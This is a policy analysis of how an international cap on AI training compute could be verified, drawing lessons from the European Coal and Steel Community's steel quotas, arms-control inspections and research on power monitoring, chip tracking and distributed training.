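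A cheat could also divide the chips among many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how hard these "islands" would be to find in the United States. An island of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. It would stand out on its own meter because it runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing time. It could pass unnoticed behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the island, and about 235,000 American sites are that large.

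An inspector would then have to visit some of these sites at random. If *k* of *N* possible sites contain an island, and inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance of missing every island is roughly:

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over two years would need about 131 islands. With 235,000 possible sites, 5,300 visits would leave a 5 per cent chance of finding none of the islands. The table gives Parshall's annual figures for three sizes of run.

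| Size of the hidden run | Islands of 16 chips | Visits a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

The smallest run is the hardest to catch because it uses fewer islands. Catching it still takes fewer visits than the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency makes each year. In Parshall's worst case, where small islands are hidden behind much larger hosts, the number of visits rises to about 40,000 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

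These estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the island, and that nobody has falsified the electricity readings. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company on its own territory. It fails when the government itself is hiding the chips, because it can falsify the readings and choose which buildings foreign inspectors may enter.

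Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the readings on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. But that comparison would not reveal an AI developer who paid for the electricity, because the two figures would match.

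### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A tonne of steel was the same quantity in 1988 as in 1980, so a quota of 50,000 tonnes allowed the same amount of steel for as long as the Commission left it in place. A FLOP is also a constant unit, but developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same number of FLOPs.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year.
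- *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3 times a year, from the falling cost of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, it includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text.
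- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already achieved.

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a cap fixed for three years becomes *g*³ times looser. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column shows how many H100s could reach the tightened cap in 29 days, the time 10,000 of them would need to reach the original cap.

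| Yearly gain | What 10²⁵ FLOP would be worth after three years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed to keep capability constant | H100s that could reach that cap in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 1,250 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 370 |
| 10 times | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 10 |
| 50 times | 1.25 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

Even the case in the second row is a serious problem for a verifier. A cluster of 370 H100s is far below the size that satellites reliably detect, so within three years a cheat could use an ordinary building for work that once needed a 10-megawatt data centre. Chips hidden when the agreement began would also become more dangerous each year, even if their owner never acquired more.

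The loosening might be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the main improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Switching from an older network design to the transformer, which modern language models use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress therefore came from developers applying a few good ideas at ever larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have looked much smaller if training runs had not grown.

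But counting on this would be risky. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten million times below the cap in the table. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, and notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Assuming a threefold gain each year would be cautious but not alarmist.

This difference weakens any lesson that depends on a lasting reference figure. The Commission could calculate a steelworks' reference production once and apply a new percentage each quarter. To keep capability constant, a compute agreement would have to lower its cap by 24 per cent every quarter if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and by 44 per cent if it rose tenfold. Alpha Steel's cut of 35.62 per cent falls between these figures, but the Commission applied it to a fixed reference, whereas the compute cuts would compound.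 A quarterly review is still worth copying, though reviewers would have less reliable information, because nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency as well as the Commission could count steel.

### Training one model at several sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. In a method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips, or islands, each train their own copy of the model for a while before combining their updates. The islands communicate much less often, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. Parshall calculates that splitting a run this way adds little to the total compute unless there are many islands with limited memory and slow connections.

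Limiting memory is the most promising intervention, because each island must hold the whole model. A draft agreement from MIRI would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100s or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. With so little memory on each island, the developer has to train a smaller model on more data, which takes more compute to reach the same performance. By Parshall's figures, the limit would raise the number of islands needed from 1,313 to 33,838 for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only from 131 to 298 for 10²⁶ and from 13 to 15 for 10²⁵. It would therefore be a strong defence against the largest runs but a weak one against the smaller runs that better algorithms will make dangerous.

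*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests three further responses. Governments could lower the maximum size of an unregistered cluster, though this would bring many more owners under inspection. They could ask internet providers to look for the regular exchanges between islands, though a competent cheat could disguise the traffic. Or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies. Parshall expects each island to need a technician's visit about once a year, and 130 islands would mean up to 130 hosts, along with electricians and facilities staff who might notice something odd. So a protected reporting channel could be more useful here than another sensor.

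The ECSC dealt adequately with firms that had several declared plants. A steelmaker filed a levy form for each establishment, but its quota covered the whole company, so it gained nothing by moving production between plants. A compute agreement could similarly count all of a developer's FLOP together, including work on rented chips. Distributed training weakens this approach only when the developer's return omits some of the sites.

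### Checking what researchers work on

If better algorithms can undo a cap, governments may want to restrict the research that produces them. The ECSC provides no model for this. It spent part of the levy on technical research, and Article 65 prohibited firms from agreeing to restrict technical development.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers 28 possible mechanisms. The central difficulty is that research can need very little equipment. Researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A chip count could therefore show that a developer had done no large training run without revealing anything about its new algorithms.

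Two things make monitoring AI research less hopeless. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers need bigger and more visible clusters to find out which ones matter. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models. Inspectors could interview them, ask them to register experiments in advance and station auditors in their companies, much as American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could review a company's code and report only suspected violations, though inspectors would have to be sure that it had checked all the code.

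Scher guesses that a criminal ban on efficiency research would reduce effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and each doubling of efficiency took ten times as long as a result, efficiency would grow about 1.26 times a year instead of 10 times. Over three years, a fixed cap would loosen by a factor of two instead of a thousand. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could therefore keep a cap useful for much longer.

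The calculation assumes that progress depends on human effort. AI systems already do some of the research at leading companies, and anyone with enough chips can run many copies of them. As these systems do more of the research, inspectors will learn less from interviewing people and will have to examine what the systems are working on. A state that keeps foreigners out of its military data centres would probably also keep them out of its classified research programmes, as Barnett notes. A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, so an agreement that depends on one would be harder to verify than anything the ECSC attempted.

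### Rivals without a common court

The six member states of the ECSC were allies, and their companies had to obey the Court of Justice, which had the final say in disputes with the High Authority. The Court decided whether the High Authority could estimate Leone's scrap from electricity use, and annulled part of the assessment when better evidence appeared. The United States and China share no court that could settle a disagreement over a power reading or make a company in the other country pay.

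Technical evidence makes the lack of a judge more serious. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a failed check does not show what caused it. If a data centre's records do not match its hashes, the operator may have cheated, a component may have failed, or the verifier's software may be wrong. If states excuse every mismatch, cheating becomes safer, but if they treat every one as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement.

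The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, shows how such a dispute can end. The treaty created a commission where the two governments could discuss compliance, but the commission could not impose a ruling. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014. Russia denied it, no neutral body could decide the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

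National courts could fill part of the gap if each government passed a law binding its own companies, as American law already binds American companies abroad in some cases. Veld and Baker, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. This gives the American government some influence over foreign sites, but none over a data centre that a Chinese company runs in China.

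The lack of a court makes the lessons about fines, compensation for leaked secrets, and who has to prove an estimate wrong less applicable to compute agreements. The lessons about producing evidence apply better, because a verifier can still compare two sets of records, choose samples at random, and tell the other government exactly what does not match. The parties could also agree beforehand on how to repeat a failed test and how many unexplained failures would entitle inspectors to wider access.

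### What arms control offers

For thirteen years under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found this kind of mutual inspection in 95 per cent of the bilateral arrangements in their database of arms-control treaties. It suits rivals because neither has to trust a third party, and if one side refuses access, the other can do the same. An agreement between the United States and China could begin with permanent teams at each other's largest data centres.

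Several bilateral treaties also set a useful precedent by prohibiting each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other means of remote surveillance. Some prohibited concealment as well. A compute agreement could forbid operators to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment. Disguising it would then be a violation that the other side could see, regardless of what the chips inside were doing.

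AI monitors could combine evidence the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares a state's declarations with the agency's own inspection results and with outside information such as trade data and scientific papers. Outside researchers could start to build a public database of AI information without any government's consent. Krawec rates detailed hardware inventories as much less feasible at present, because no central body has the power to demand them.

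Nuclear inspectors have never had to cover as many private businesses as compute inspectors might have to. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at roughly 1,300 facilities, or about 2.3 per facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. Covering all of them at the IAEA's rate would take 23,000 to 69,000 activities a year. Many of these sites do no AI training, but inspectors would have to find out which. Staff would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of arms-control inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

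Arms inspectors also measure physical things against agreed standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do. It has less force against a limit on chips, because inspectors can count them. It has some force against a limit on FLOP, because the verifier has to establish which calculations were part of training.

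No inspection system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they will accept. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to the security magazine War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements and neither came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required the inspections. Rival states might reach a similar compromise on compute by limiting large training runs and exempting small clusters and research. Such a treaty would be easier to verify, but algorithms would keep improving through the exempted work.

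### Where compute is easier to check

The High Authority had to collect declarations from about a thousand mines and steel firms, but a verifier of new AI chips could begin with far fewer companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors at its factories and at the few plants that package the chips could record almost every new chip before it reached a customer. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at these sites, whereas closing a few scrap yards would not have stopped the supply of scrap.

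Ansari warns that concentrated chip production is a temporary advantage, because production may spread before the necessary monitoring technology is ready. Barnett is less worried about the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. They agree that concentration helps most with chips that the factories have not yet sold.

Chips are also easier to trace than steel because they have serial numbers, which are backed by secret keys in many recent chips. A verifier who finds a registered chip in the wrong place can discover who bought it, which an inspector could not do with a tonne of scrap.

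Chips can also record their own work. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, the data it moves and the power it uses. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and an owner may be able to change the readings, so they are not yet fit for use against a hostile operator. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit in advance to records linking each computation to a particular chip and time, and that the verifier then examine a random sample. Steel furnaces produced no automatic record nearly as detailed, and the High Authority depended on what employees wrote in the log.

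### Is verification feasible now?

Harack and colleagues make the most carefully argued optimistic case. They forecast that data-centre rules could be verifiable after five years of serious effort, even assuming that distributed training works well, algorithms improve rapidly and armed forces use AI for secret work. Their scheme needs simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate facility that both sides trust to repeat sensitive calculations.

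Scher and Thiergart think that states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. They concede that most of the technical methods need years of development, but argue that inspectors with enough access can do much of the same work. A hostile state that would not let inspectors examine its software could switch off its chips and let the inspectors confirm that no power was reaching the chips. This last resort needs no new technology, but it is very costly because the chips could no longer serve customers, and a government would agree to it only in a grave emergency.

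The sceptics have good evidence, including Ansari's review of hardware mechanisms, that the less intrusive methods are unfinished. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts who disagreed about whether hardware checks between states were possible. The most optimistic expected to have them in production after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought they would never work. Power measurements are further along. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which models a data centre and its meter, concludes that an outside meter can detect training in which the chips work in step, although it would also flag other work with a similar rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation an operator could hide within a given power record.

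Much of the disagreement is about access. Two governments willing to admit each other's inspectors could probably start counting declared chips and watching large data centres now, as the optimists argue. But the sceptics are right that nobody has shown how to do this while protecting military and commercial secrets, and rival governments are most likely to insist on that protection. Better hardware would help protect those secrets, but it would not help inspectors find a cluster of a few hundred chips that didn't have it installed.

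A trial against people who are trying to cheat would provide better evidence than another expert forecast. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls for such a trial, since the United States already needs to know where its chips have gone. Smugglers would test the location checks and video inspections under realistic pressure. The trial would be less informative about a government that hides its own chips, because it can control the building, the power company and the network around them.
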